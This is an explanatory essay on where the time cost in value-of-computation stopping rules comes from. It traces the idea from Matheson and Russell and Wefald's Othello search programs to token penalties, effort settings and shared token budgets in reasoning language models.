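# Where the cost of thinking time comes from in models of the value of computation

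## What the cost of thinking is and why its source matters

Many computer programs can improve a decision by working on it for longer. A chess program, for example, usually finds a better move if it examines more positions. But thinking takes time, and time often has a cost, so the program must decide both which move to play and whether to keep searching before playing it. Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with the second decision. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from a computation, minus the computation's cost. Most of the mathematics concerns the improvement. The cost is often simply given as a number, and where that number comes from is a separate question.

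The object level decides what to do or what to answer, and the metalevel decides which computations to run and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) makes this distinction for game-playing programs, where the object level picks a move and the metalevel picks which sequences of future moves to explore. The controller is the part of the system that makes the metalevel decisions. The query is the problem given to the system, without any information about the circumstances in which someone posed it. For example, a query might be a chess position without the time left on the clock, or a list of symptoms without any indication of how long the patient can wait.

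Control is easiest when the object level runs an anytime algorithm, one that can stop at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) credits the idea to Dean and Boddy and to Horvitz, who called such algorithms "flexible". The paper's simple example is iterative deepening in game programs. The program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it finished. An answer is always ready, so the controller only has to decide whether to return it now or keep searching.

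### The stopping rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to keep computing while the expected benefit of more computation exceeds its time cost, the amount subtracted because the computation takes time. The natural extension to several possible computations, given by Russell in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), is to run the one with the highest net value, repeat until none has a positive net value, and then take the action that looks best.

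Suppose a program scores its decisions from 0 to 1, and its controller estimates that ten more seconds of thinking will add 0.05 to the value of the decision. If time costs 0.002 per second, ten seconds cost 0.02, the net value is +0.03, and the program should keep thinking. If time costs 0.01 per second, ten seconds cost 0.10, the net value is −0.05, and the program should answer at once. The break-even point is 0.005 per second. The right decision therefore depends on the time cost, even when the problem and the estimated benefit of more thinking stay the same. The time cost works as an exchange rate between seconds and decision quality, and the program can't determine it by studying the problem.

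This dependence also holds for a controller that plans a series of computations. Hay and colleagues treat the metalevel problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the controller either runs another computation at a fixed cost *c*, or stops and receives the expected value of the action that currently looks best. They prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. The value of perfect information is how much the decision would improve if the controller could learn the true worth of every action. The limit applies only to the average, so in some problems an unlucky run can still go on for a very long time.

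Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of computations in one small case. A program must choose between an option whose success rate it knows and another whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each computation simulates the second option once, at a fixed cost *c*. The best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 122 when *c* is 0.002 and 22 when *c* is 0.01. Hay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a fixed cost of computation is itself a simplification.

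Finding the best policy exactly often takes too much computation, so many controllers use a myopic rule, which values each computation as if it were the last one allowed. This rule tends to stop too early. Take the same small case and let the known option succeed 70% of the time. The unknown option starts with an estimated success rate of 1/2. One simulated success raises the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.70, so a single simulation can never change the choice and the myopic rule stops before running any. Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4, and they happen a third of the time. A plan to run one simulation, and a second if the first succeeds, therefore gains about 0.017 on average. At 0.002 per simulation, its average cost is 0.003. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule continues, the best policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late.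 When a program stops too soon, the cause may therefore be the myopic rule rather than a badly set time cost.

### From Matheson to Russell and Wefald

The idea predates most of the programs that use it. In *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, Matheson (1968) asked how a decision-maker should choose the most economic way of analysing a problem before deciding it. Matheson first sets out the primary decision, then scores several procedures, including Monte Carlo analysis (repeated random sampling) and numerical analysis, by combining the stakes of that decision with a model of each procedure. The paper uses a bid as its worked example.

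In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed a similar way of controlling chess search. He later distinguished ordinary or "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which Russell and Subramanian quote as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian add that metalevel computations also take time, and that the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level problem. This is one reason they prefer to seek the best program a given machine can run (bounded optimality) rather than the best deliberation for each decision.

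Good's phrase does not specify what the deliberation costs are. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) partly fills this gap. It splits the overall value of a computation into an object-related part, the worth of the best action now available, and an inference-related part, the harm that comes from the computing itself. For a medical expert system, the second part includes the cost a physician attaches to a delayed decision and the cost of not being able to follow the machine's reasoning. The cost of delay varies with the stakes and urgency of the situation, and the controller may be uncertain about it. Horvitz's diagram of a diagnosis problem includes nodes for the disease and the evidence, and adds nodes for delay and deadline, which are facts about the case but not part of the medical question. Two years later, *Reflection and action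 under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation as the gain in object-level utility minus the cost of the extra computing, for cases where the two are additive.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald arrived at the same quantity through work on game-playing. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treated each step of a search as a decision, just like an action in the world. They valued each step as if it were the last, but showed that this assumption fails in general. According to Furcy's 1999 summary of their 1991 book, *Do the right thing*, they also held that metareasoning is domain-independent because it needs the expected utilities of computations but not knowledge of what the object-level decisions are about. Liu (1999), in a summary of the chapter *Rational Metareasoning*, describes a helpful simplification,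 the separable time cost, which depends only on how long the computation takes and not on which action follows or on the state of the world.

Horvitz's physician and Russell and Wefald's search program lead to different views of the cost of thinking time. If the cost is separable, an agent can calculate it from the elapsed time and a rate. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja describe a planner that always has a current best plan and must choose between carrying it out and improving it. They observe that the planner can make this choice without perceiving its environment. That is right, but their description assumes that time has a cost, and somebody or something still has to specify how large it is.

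### Where a time cost can come from

The grounding of a time cost is the fact about the world that determines it. In the weakest case there is hardly any such fact, and a designer adjusts the number until the program performs well. A company may charge for compute, including each further step of reasoning. A chess player has one clock for many moves, so time spent on one move is unavailable for the others. A user may be losing working time while waiting for the result. A patient may get worse while a diagnostic program runs. A traveller may have a bus to catch, in which case the deadline matters more than the individual seconds before it. Or a robot's surroundings may change while it is thinking, so that its finished plan no longer fits the room.

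Different sources of the cost of thinking time can all give the same value in the stopping rule, such as 0.01 per second, but working out that value requires very different knowledge for each source.

### Designer-set, supplied or modelled

The knowledge of the outside world that a grounding needs can be designer-set, supplied or modelled. It is designer-set if an engineer fixes a constant in advance, say 0.002 per second, and the program uses it for every query. It is supplied if it arrives at run time through a signal such as the current price of compute or an urgency level that a user picks from a menu. It is modelled if the controller makes the prediction itself, for instance by forecasting that each second of delay will lower the value of the best available treatment by 0.01.

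The test concerns the information the controller needs, regardless of what other people knew beforehand. An engineer who settles on 0.002 may have watched hundreds of users at work, but only the number goes into the program. This keeps the controller simple, but a constant cannot adjust to circumstances. In the example above, a controller fixed at 0.002 will always take the extra ten seconds, and on a day when the true rate is 0.01 it loses 0.05 each time. A controller fixed at 0.01 will never take them, and on quiet days, when the true rate is 0.002, it forgoes 0.03 each time.

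A supplied signal avoids both errors if it is a cost or if a fixed rule can convert it into one. A price per second meets this condition, but a blood pressure reading alone does not, because it doesn't show how ten more minutes of computing would affect the patient. If the designer has written a table that assigns a time cost to each range of blood pressure, the controller can look up the cost without predicting anything. If the controller instead uses the reading to work out how the patient will probably fare, it has a model.

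In trained systems, it is harder to distinguish forecasting from a learned response to outside conditions. Suppose engineers train a diagnostic program on many past cases and reward it according to patient outcomes. It may learn to answer sooner when the heart rate is high. This response may well be a good one, but it need not involve a forecast, because the program could have learned only a link between that input and stopping earlier. An explicit predictive model takes the present state and a length of delay and returns a likely later state, from which the controller can calculate what the delay would cost.

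The two systems respond differently when the world changes. If a new drug slows the disease, an engineer can enter the new rate of decline into the model, and the stopping times adjust. The trained policy keeps stopping early until someone retrains it. Behaviour on familiar cases will not always distinguish the two, since a large network could in principle have learned to compute something like a forecast internally. Without evidence of that, it is more cautious to say that the network is given the signal and that training has fixed its response.

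### Tools that choose their own computations

The answer matters for the proposal to make AI safer by building tools instead of agents. A tool AI answers questions and leaves all action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and does nothing further. Part of the appeal is that such a system could have a lot of information about its subject and very little about the situation around it. If deciding how long to think requires a model of that situation, a tool without one would use its time less well. If a constant or a posted price is enough, builders can leave the model out without making the tool worse in this way.

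In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that pure tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic, because people want things done and a human who must approve every step slows the process down. The second is that inference and learning become more efficient when an algorithm can choose what to compute on. Gwern lists such choices at every level, including which parts of an input to attend to, which data to train on, and how long to keep computing. Networks with "adaptive computation" spend more steps on the hard parts of a problem and fewer on the easy ones, so they run faster for a given accuracy than networks with a fixed number of steps. A tool that makes such choices is already somewhat like an agent, even if it only outputs an answer.

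There is a strong case for letting a system choose its own computations, and the stopping rule above is a small example. But Gwern describes adaptive computation as working within a given computational budget, which a designer can set. The network has to estimate which parts of the problem are hard, and it can do this from the query and its own progress. It needs no information about why the budget is that size.

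Gwern also claims more broadly that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that an algorithm can do more when it can model and control more layers of that environment. Whether choosing how long to think leads a tool to model or control more of its environment depends on where the cost of thinking time comes from. A tool that pays a posted price for compute can simply read the price. But if a patient is getting worse while the tool works, the tool must predict how fast, unless a person or another system supplies that prediction.

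## An Othello program whose time cost was set by tuning

The time cost in the Othello programs that grew out of Russell and Wefald's work had hardly any basis. Their theory starts from the utility an agent loses by acting later than it could have, but Russell set the number in the program by adjusting it until the program could compete with a standard opponent. Going through the derivation of the time cost one assumption at a time shows how the number lost its connection to that loss.

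### Three steps from a late action to a time cost

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, sets out the derivation from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book. Let A be an action and S the computations that come before it. U([A, [S]]) is the utility of the state the world ends up in after the agent runs S and then takes A. This utility depends only on the external part of the state, meaning the world outside the agent's memory and processing, so a computation can do harm only through what changes outside while it runs.

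The first step splits this utility in two:

U([A, [S]]) = U_I(A) − C(A, S)

*Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (Farquhar, 2004) defines the intrinsic utility of an action, U_I(A), as its value if the agent takes it in the state where the thinking began. C(A, S) is the amount by which running S first reduces that value. Suppose a controller monitors an overheating vessel in a chemical plant and scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Opening a relief valve now is worth 0.80, and opening it after ten seconds of computation is worth 0.75, so C is 0.05. This step always holds, because C is defined as the difference between the two values. C can be negative, for instance if the vessel is cooling and the valve will be safer to open later.

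The second step replaces C(A, S) with C(S), which assumes that the delay costs the same whichever action follows. Suppose the plant's other option is a full shutdown, worth 0.70 now. If ten seconds cost 0.05 either way, the valve's value falls to 0.75 and the shutdown's to 0.65, so the valve is still better. But suppose rising pressure tends to jam the valve, while the shutdown works almost as well later. After ten seconds the valve might be worth 0.60 and the shutdown 0.69. The delay would then cost 0.20 for the valve and only 0.01 for the shutdown, making the shutdown the better action even if the computation revealed nothing about either.

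When the assumption holds, delay alone never changes the ranking of the actions. The controller can then ignore the delay when estimating the benefit of a computation, and ignore the actions when estimating the cost of the delay. Farquhar adds a technical reason for keeping the two estimates separate. In a Markov decision process, the reward for each step can depend only on the current state and the step taken. The controller incurs the cost of a computation when it runs it, before choosing an action, so that cost cannot depend on which action it later chooses.

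The third step replaces C(S) with TC(|S|), where |S| is the duration of the computations. This assumes that their cost depends only on how long they take. The assumption can fail when two computations of equal length use different amounts of something else. On a battery-powered robot, ten seconds on eight processors drain more power than ten seconds on one. It can also fail when the same computation is run in different states of the world. In Farquhar's example, the cost of thinking time in a chemical plant rises sharply when a vessel is about to explode. TC assigns the same cost to ten seconds on a quiet morning and ten seconds just before the explosion, because |S| is the same.

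Farquhar's own formula keeps both the starting state of the world and the duration as inputs. It could represent the dangerous vessel, but someone would have to observe the vessel and work out how the cost varies with its condition.

After all three steps, the net value of a computation is

Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

where Δ(S) is the rise in intrinsic utility from the action that looked best before to the one that looks best afterwards.

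A separable time cost doesn't have to grow at a steady rate. Farquhar, following Horvitz, draws several shapes for it. The cost can rise with every step, jump to infinity at a deadline, do both, or stay at zero for a while before rising. In each case, a controller that knows how long it has been computing can read the cost off a curve, but such a curve doesn't let it respond to events in the plant.

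### A board that waits

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opposing discs caught in a line between two of the mover's own. The board doesn't change while a program thinks, so every legal move stays legal and is worth as much as before.

The second and third assumptions therefore hold in Othello, but only because taking time loses nothing. For every action, U([A, [S]]) equals U_I(A), and C is zero. A program that followed the derivation exactly would keep searching as long as any further step might improve its move. Time has a cost only if something outside the game, such as a tournament clock, imposes one, and Russell describes no time limit on either player. The opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips any line of play that cannot affect the result. It stopped when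 it reached that depth, however long that took.

MGSS*, the program that Russell and Wefald introduced in 1989, still needed a cost in order to stop. It builds a tree of future positions, and each computation expands one position at the edge of the tree. The program picks its steps, and decides when to play a move, by the rule of highest net value described earlier. For a step that might improve a rival to the current best move, Russell gives the expected benefit as

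E(Δ) = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's value after the step. In words, it is the average amount by which the rival will overtake the current best move, counting zero whenever it fails to. Suppose the best move scores 10, and a step has a 20% chance of raising a rival to 13 and otherwise leaves it below 10. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The program takes the step if it costs 0.5 and skips it if it costs 0.7.

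These numbers are in points of the evaluation function, the formula that scores Othello positions. The time cost has to be in the same points, but measuring time can't establish how many points a second is worth. The size of the cost matters only for some steps, though. Many positions in the tree are irrelevant, meaning that no change in their value could alter which move looks best. Expanding one of these has zero benefit, so any positive cost rules it out.

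MGSS* evaluated all the replies to a position at once. Its successor MGSS2, which Russell tested in 1990, can evaluate one reply at a time and abandon the position as soon as the replies evaluated so far make it uninteresting. MGSS2's formulas estimate the highest expected benefit per reply evaluated. Russell played it against alpha-beta from random starting positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function and alternating colours.

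| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 2 the programs tied, and MGSS2 searched about a fifth as many positions as alpha-beta. At depth 6 MGSS2 won more often while searching about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, since a given one of two equal players would score 6–2 or better about one time in seven. The difference in positions searched is far too large to be due to chance.

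Frank, in *Rational partial state-graph search*, points out that the original MGSS* played better than alpha-beta for a given number of positions searched, which does not mean that it played better for a given amount of computing time. Counting positions leaves out the time spent choosing them, even though the program was built around the cost of time. Frank also notes that the running time of MGSS* grew faster than the size of its tree. Russell's results for MGSS2 also count positions, so the same caution applies.

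### What the tuning measured

For each search depth of the alpha-beta opponent, Russell adjusted the time cost function until the program played at least as well as alpha-beta. A lower cost makes the program search more and play better. The game and its rules were the same in both matches, so the cost function needed a different setting only because the opponent was stronger.

Tuning the time cost was reasonable because Russell wanted to know whether the program chose its search steps well, and the cleanest test of that is to compare the amount of search at roughly equal playing strength. The results are therefore evidence about the benefit side of the formula. They can't show that the program stopped at the right time, because there was no independent fact about time to check the setting against.

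A tuned cost also reflects errors in the estimated benefit. Suppose a program's estimates are always half the true benefit. If each step really costs 0.4 points, the program will skip steps worth 0.6, because it estimates their benefit at 0.3. If a designer halves the cost to 0.2, the program makes exactly the right decisions, even though 0.2 is not the true cost of time. MGSS2's estimates could easily have had errors of this kind, since it approximated some of its integrals and took the spread of position values from statistics gathered on Othello.

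Tuning the time cost cannot fix some errors. MGSS* used a myopic rule, which, according to Frank, meant that it could search only until no single expansion could change the choice of move. At that point every step has an estimated benefit of zero. Subtracting any positive time cost gives a negative value, so lowering the cost from 0.2 to 0.002 makes no difference.

Russell suggests that programs could learn the value of some types of computation from experience, by checking how much their decisions improved. That should work for the benefit, since a program can check in its games whether extra search led to a better move. It would not work for the time cost in untimed games, because a program that took an hour over each move would win as often as one that found the same moves in a second.

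### A constant cost for every simulation

More than twenty years later, Hay and colleagues put the whole problem into a cleaner mathematical form. In their metalevel decision process, where every computation costs the same amount *c*, a state is the list of results from the computations run so far. The list starts empty, and each computation adds its result. The probability of each possible result follows from the earlier results by ordinary Bayesian updating. The value of a stopping policy then comes to

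E[utility of the chosen action] − *c* × E[number of computations]

This adds a fourth assumption, that TC(|S|) is linear. The function could have any shape, but a linear one gives the thousandth computation the same time cost as the first. The assumption fails if computations differ in length, as when one simulated game ends after 20 moves and another after 60, or if the tenth minute of waiting bothers people more than the first.

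In one respect the constant is more realistic than the alternative. Many programs choose their simulations with methods designed for bandit problems, in which a gambler picks among slot machines and loses money on bad choices. Hay and colleagues object that the cost of simulating an action usually doesn't depend on how good the action is. A program can simulate a disastrous move in the same time as a brilliant one. But this doesn't justify the second assumption in Russell and Wefald's derivation. Even if the plant controller could simulate the valve and the shutdown in the same time, delay would still lower the value of using the valve more than that of shutting down.

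The limit of 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, for one uncertain option against a known one, is the loosest case of a more exact limit. If the known option has a success rate of λ, the best policy runs at most

λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3

simulations of the uncertain option. The reason is that each new simulation shifts the estimate less than the one before. After *n* simulations, the next one can add at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3) to the expected value of the choice. With λ = 1/2, the first simulation is worth about 0.083, and the twenty-third is worth at most 0.01. Once this gain is no larger than *c*, the myopic rule stops. It would also stop in every state that could follow, since *n* only goes up. Hay and colleagues prove that in such a case the best policy stops as well, and solving for *n* gives the limit.

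With λ = 1/2, this gives the earlier limit of 22 simulations for *c* = 0.01, and 247 for *c* = 0.001. If the known option succeeds 90% of the time, there is less room for improvement, and the limits fall to 6 and 87. The query includes λ but not *c*, and lowering *c* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit about elevenfold when λ is 1/2.

A low cost per simulation, *c*, also makes the metalevel problem harder to solve. The computing needed to find the best policy for this small case grows with 1/*c*², so reducing *c* tenfold requires about a hundred times as much computing. Hay and colleagues recommend the exact method for cases where each simulation has a high cost or the decision is critical.

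They also tested policies that need less computation on problems with 25 uncertain options, averaging over 1,000 trials. They scored each policy by its regret, defined as the shortfall from the best option plus the cost of all the simulations. A "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of simulations ahead but considers only one option at a time, had the lowest regret. The myopic rule's performance levelled off as *c* fell, because it soon reached a state where no single simulation could change the choice. MGSS* had the same problem.

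### Putting time into the state

With a constant cost, past effort doesn't affect the decision to continue. Hay and colleagues give an example in which this has a strange result. The known option succeeds half the time, and the uncertain one succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. The only relevant evidence is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so whenever the two are equal, the controller is back where it started. If the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too, whether the controller has run two simulations or 200. Long runs are unlikely, but there is no upper limit on the number of simulations.

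Now suppose that each of the first 100 simulations costs 0.001 and each later one costs 0.1, perhaps because a meeting begins. When successes and failures are equal, one more simulation adds about 0.028 to the expected value of the choice, so it is worth running at the lower cost. It isn't worth running at the higher cost, because even complete knowledge of the uncertain option would add only about 0.083. The controller should therefore continue after a tie at 40 simulations and stop after a tie at 100, but the difference between successes and failures is zero in both cases, so it can't decide from that difference alone.

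Hay and colleagues propose including the elapsed time or the total past cost in the state to represent a deadline or a budget. This remedy lets the controller follow a changing cost, but someone still has to provide the schedule, which in the example requires knowing about the meeting.

The remedy may also be inefficient for a program that has to learn its policy. Hay and colleagues call the fixed cost a simplification in a footnote, and credit Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, with the precise conditions under which it is valid. Harada studies learning problems that end after a limited time. Standard methods for problems that never end can handle these if time is added to the state, but Harada argues that this wastes existing knowledge of the environment's structure. Harada prefers to keep time as a distinct part of the environment model, which can then also represent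 actions of random duration.

The derivation above shows that two conditions are together enough for a fixed cost. Every computation must take equally long, and every second must cost the same regardless of when it falls, the state of the world or which action comes next. The first condition can be relaxed. If simulations vary in length at random, independently of their results, and the controller can't predict which ones will be long, it can use their average cost and make the same decisions. The second condition is harder to relax, because a controller that ignores a predictable rise in the cost per second will stop too late.

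### Who knows what the number stands for

The controller in MGSS2 needs the position on the board, an evaluation function, statistics about how much search tends to change a position's value, and the time cost. The first three concern Othello, so any knowledge of the world beyond the board has to be in the time cost. Because the designer set that cost, the program needs no model of the outside world.

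An Othello program runs equally well whatever its time cost represents, but the designer needs to know what it represents to update it correctly. Suppose a tuned program has a time cost of 0.5 points per position, and its owner moves it to a computer that is twice as fast. If the 0.5 represents the patience of a person waiting for a move, it should fall to 0.25, because each position now takes half as long. If the designer chose 0.5 so that the program would match an alpha-beta search of depth 6, it should stay the same, because the computer's speed doesn't affect how many positions the program needs to examine to match that search.

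Learning can do much of the designer's other work without changing this. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to train a policy for choosing the next computation in the board game Hex. The policy started as a copy of UCT, a widely used rule for choosing which line of play to simulate next, and after training it beat UCT when the number of computations was small. Its input was the internal state of the search. A policy can therefore get better at judging which computations are useful without any information about why computations are scarce.

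Hay and colleagues also tuned a cost by experiment for Go. They modified Pachi, an open-source Go program, to stop simulating once the estimated value of another simulation fell below a constant threshold. For a range of thresholds and simulation budgets, they played 1,000 games on a 9×9 board against a version that used UCT. A threshold of 0.000001 was almost always better than UCT, and with 10,000 simulations per move the modified program won 64% of the games. If a win is worth 1, this threshold makes the cost of 10,000 simulations 0.01, or one percentage point of winning chance. The modified program also chose its simulations differently, so the 64% does not reflect the stopping rule alone. Because the program compared the threshold with an upper bound on the value of a simulation, the best threshold partly corrects for the looseness of that bound, much as in Othello.

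The Go constant nevertheless has a basis that the Othello constant lacked. When the program stopped early, it saved its unused simulations for the next move, so the cost of a simulation now is the value of having one more later in the game. Hay and colleagues doubted that this value could be estimated accurately, and supposed that a fixed number for each type of problem and each program would be good enough. The results partly support this, but saving simulations helped most at intermediate budgets. With very few simulations per move, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, an extra simulation later was worth little. The true cost of a simulation therefore varied with the budget, while the threshold stayed at 0.000001.

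## Language models charged by the token

Developers pay for a language model's reasoning by the token, whereas nobody pays for an Othello program's search by the step. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Each token of that chain uses compute, and the company that runs the model usually charges a listed price per token. It should be easy to base a time cost on this public price, but the penalty researchers use when they train models to save tokens may be unrelated to it.

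### A penalty on every token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into a model's training. For a question x with the correct answer y, they score a chain of thought z by

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the preceding chain of thought, and l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain. The first two terms measure the benefit of the reasoning. The last term is a separable time cost with a constant rate γ, like the fixed cost per simulation in the model of Hay and colleagues.

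Suppose the cost per token, γ, is 0.1 and a chain of 10 tokens raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or 1.39, and the cost is 1.0, so the reward is 0.39. A chain of 20 tokens that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 has a gain of 1.50 and a cost of 2.0, so its reward is −0.50.

The formula needs the correct answer, so it works only during training. For each question, the model writes four chains, and the training program keeps those that score above the average of the four. It then fine-tunes the model on the chains it kept, and repeats the process five times. After training, nobody calculates a reward, and the model stops reasoning based on what it learned.

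De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4,096 questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. They compared the results with STaR, a similar method that selects reasoning chains by whether their answers are correct, regardless of length. The 3-billion model used 171 tokens per question on average, compared with 223 under STaR, and the 8-billion model used 146, compared with 215. Both models were slightly more accurate than with STaR, but the differences were within the margin of error.

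A model could save tokens by reasoning less about everything, so the test questions were also split into easy ones, which the model could answer without reasoning, and hard ones, which it couldn't. With the penalty, the smaller model's chains of reasoning were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% shorter with STaR. The larger model's were 36% shorter with either method. The penalty made both models' reasoning shorter, but it made only the smaller model better at matching the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

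They chose γ = 0.1 to bring the costs and the gains to a similar scale, and report that small changes to it made little difference. The number doesn't correspond to an amount of money, time or energy. Taken literally, it is also very high. A correct answer that starts with a probability of 5% can become at most 20 times as likely, which is a gain of 3.0 and offsets the cost of only 30 tokens. The trained models wrote about five times that many. One likely reason is that training compares the four chains only with each other. If all four have negative rewards, the least bad ones still pass the filter, even though a model following the stopping rule would not have reasoned at all. So γ sets how strongly training favours shorter chains, but we can learn little from it about whether reasoning is worth its cost.

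### A model that picks its own effort

In a more recent design, the model first selects how much to think. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The first token of each response selects a mode, which is NoThink for a quick answer, Short for brief reasoning, or Long for extended reasoning. During training, an answer that came after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short counted as wrong, while Long had no such cap.

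A correct answer after L tokens earns

- 1.3 × 0.99984^L in NoThink
- 1.2 × 0.99994^L in Short
- 1.0 in Long, whatever its length.

A wrong answer earns 0, and a response that selects no mode earns −0.5. At 256 tokens, a correct answer earns 1.25 in NoThink, 1.18 in Short and 1.00 in Long. Correct answers earn the same in NoThink and Short at about 800 tokens, and the same in Short and Long at about 3,000. If the model could solve a problem 70% of the time with 800 tokens in Short, it would earn an average of 0.7 × 1.14, or 0.80. Long would then be the better choice only if it succeeded more than 80% of the time.

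This time cost isn't separable, because the discount multiplies the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns the same reward after 3,000 tokens as after 30. Within the Long mode, extra tokens don't reduce the reward even when the answer is right, and the model loses only the bonus it gave up by not choosing a briefer mode.

On 500 held-out problems, the mean response length fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model mostly used NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest. Without further training, it used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 12% fewer on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. An earlier version with two modes had failed on a number puzzle called Countdown. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using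 more tokens didn't turn failures into correct solutions, so distinguishing between the modes brought no benefit and the model soon used only one.

Kassenaar and colleagues set the bonuses and discounts so that each mode would earn the most reward over a certain range of lengths. They add that the caps must suit the lengths typical of the task. The designer chooses these numbers, as with γ. Neither trained model needs any information about the world outside the question, and neither would adjust if the price of compute halved.

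A model that varies its effort with difficulty has not necessarily learned a cost of computation. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) found that models switched to more economical strategies on larger logic puzzles without any explicit reward for saving compute.

### The price list and the effort setting

Developers pay money for a commercial model's thinking, and Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured how much that thinking improved decisions. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample was worth 1 and accepting a bad one −1. They could calculate the best choice exactly, and ignored time in this part of the study. Without thinking, the model's decisions fell short of the best choice by 0.268 on average. With thinking at low effort, the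 shortfall was 0.057, and the cost at list prices rose from about $0.00031 to $0.00055 per decision.

The extra thinking therefore cost $0.00024 and improved the average decision by 0.21 points, so it was worth buying if a full point was worth more than about $0.0011. The price list doesn't include the value of a good sample, so somebody must also put a dollar value on a better answer to turn dollars per token into a time cost. This may be easy for a laboratory, but a model that receives only the query may have no information about whether the samples it is sorting are cheap or irreplaceable.

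In this study, a developer can provide part of that information through the model's settings. For Haiku 5.5, the developer can turn thinking off or set it to low, medium or high effort. The model then sets the number of thinking tokens, which may be zero. A separate limit caps the length of the response. Developers can't turn thinking off entirely for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its most restrictive setting allows none before the answer. De Sabbata and colleagues mention that users of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could set the reasoning budget themselves.

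A limit of 2,000 tokens constrains a model but doesn't help it decide whether those tokens are worth using. An effort level works more like a price, because it affects how readily the model continues on any question. The level is supplied to the model, but not as a number. The provider determines what "low" means in practice, and the developer chooses the level. If the provider halved the list price, a model set to "low" would behave as before until the developer chose a different level.

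Developers can easily choose the wrong effort level, because they don't see the benefit of each level in advance. In the laboratory decisions, medium and high effort brought no detectable improvement over low effort, although high effort raised the cost to $0.00075. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users for an acceptable error rate instead. The method uses test questions with known answers to find two stopping thresholds. The model stops when its confidence is high enough, or when its confidence is rising too slowly for a correct answer to be likely. An error rate is easier to understand than a price per token, but it leaves the price implicit. A user who accepts a 5% error rate might be accepting 100 extra tokens per question on one task and 10,000 on another.

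### The shadow price of a shared budget

A token budget shared across several questions creates a time cost even when nobody charges for individual tokens. The budget's shadow price is the value lost on other questions when the model spends one more token on the current one. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens left for two questions. Spending them on the current question would raise its chance of success on that question by 0.1, while spending them on the next question would raise its chance there by 0.2, so the model should move on. If the gain on the next question were only 0.05, the model should stay. The current question and the model's progress on it are the same in both cases, so the decision can't be made from that question alone.

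*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the shadow price as the total gain across a batch of questions from one more token of budget. In the best allocation, each question that gets any tokens receives them until the next token would add exactly the shadow price. If one question would gain more from another token than a second question would lose by giving one up, moving a token to the first would raise the total.

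This condition alone isn't enough, because reasoning often achieves nothing until it reaches a minimum length. Suppose a hard problem has a 30% chance of success with 2,500 tokens and no chance with fewer than 2,000. At a shadow price of 0.0002 per token, the attempt costs 0.5 and the model should skip the problem. At 0.0001, it costs 0.25 and is worth making. Under a myopic rule that evaluates one token at a time, the model would skip the problem at either price, because the first token adds nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore compare the total gain on a question with the total cost, and give the question no tokens if the cost is higher.

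The program CLEAR estimates from the text of each question how many tokens a solution needs. It then searches for the shadow price of a token at which the batch uses exactly the available budget. With an average of 256 tokens per question, it got 14.6% of a mixed set of mathematics problems right, compared with 3.0% when every question got an equal share. On a mostly easy set, the figures were 33.0% and 9.0%. With 2,048 tokens per question, the advantage shrank to 1.2 percentage points on the mixed set and disappeared on the easy one. This fits the theory, in which the shadow price approaches zero as the budget becomes ample.

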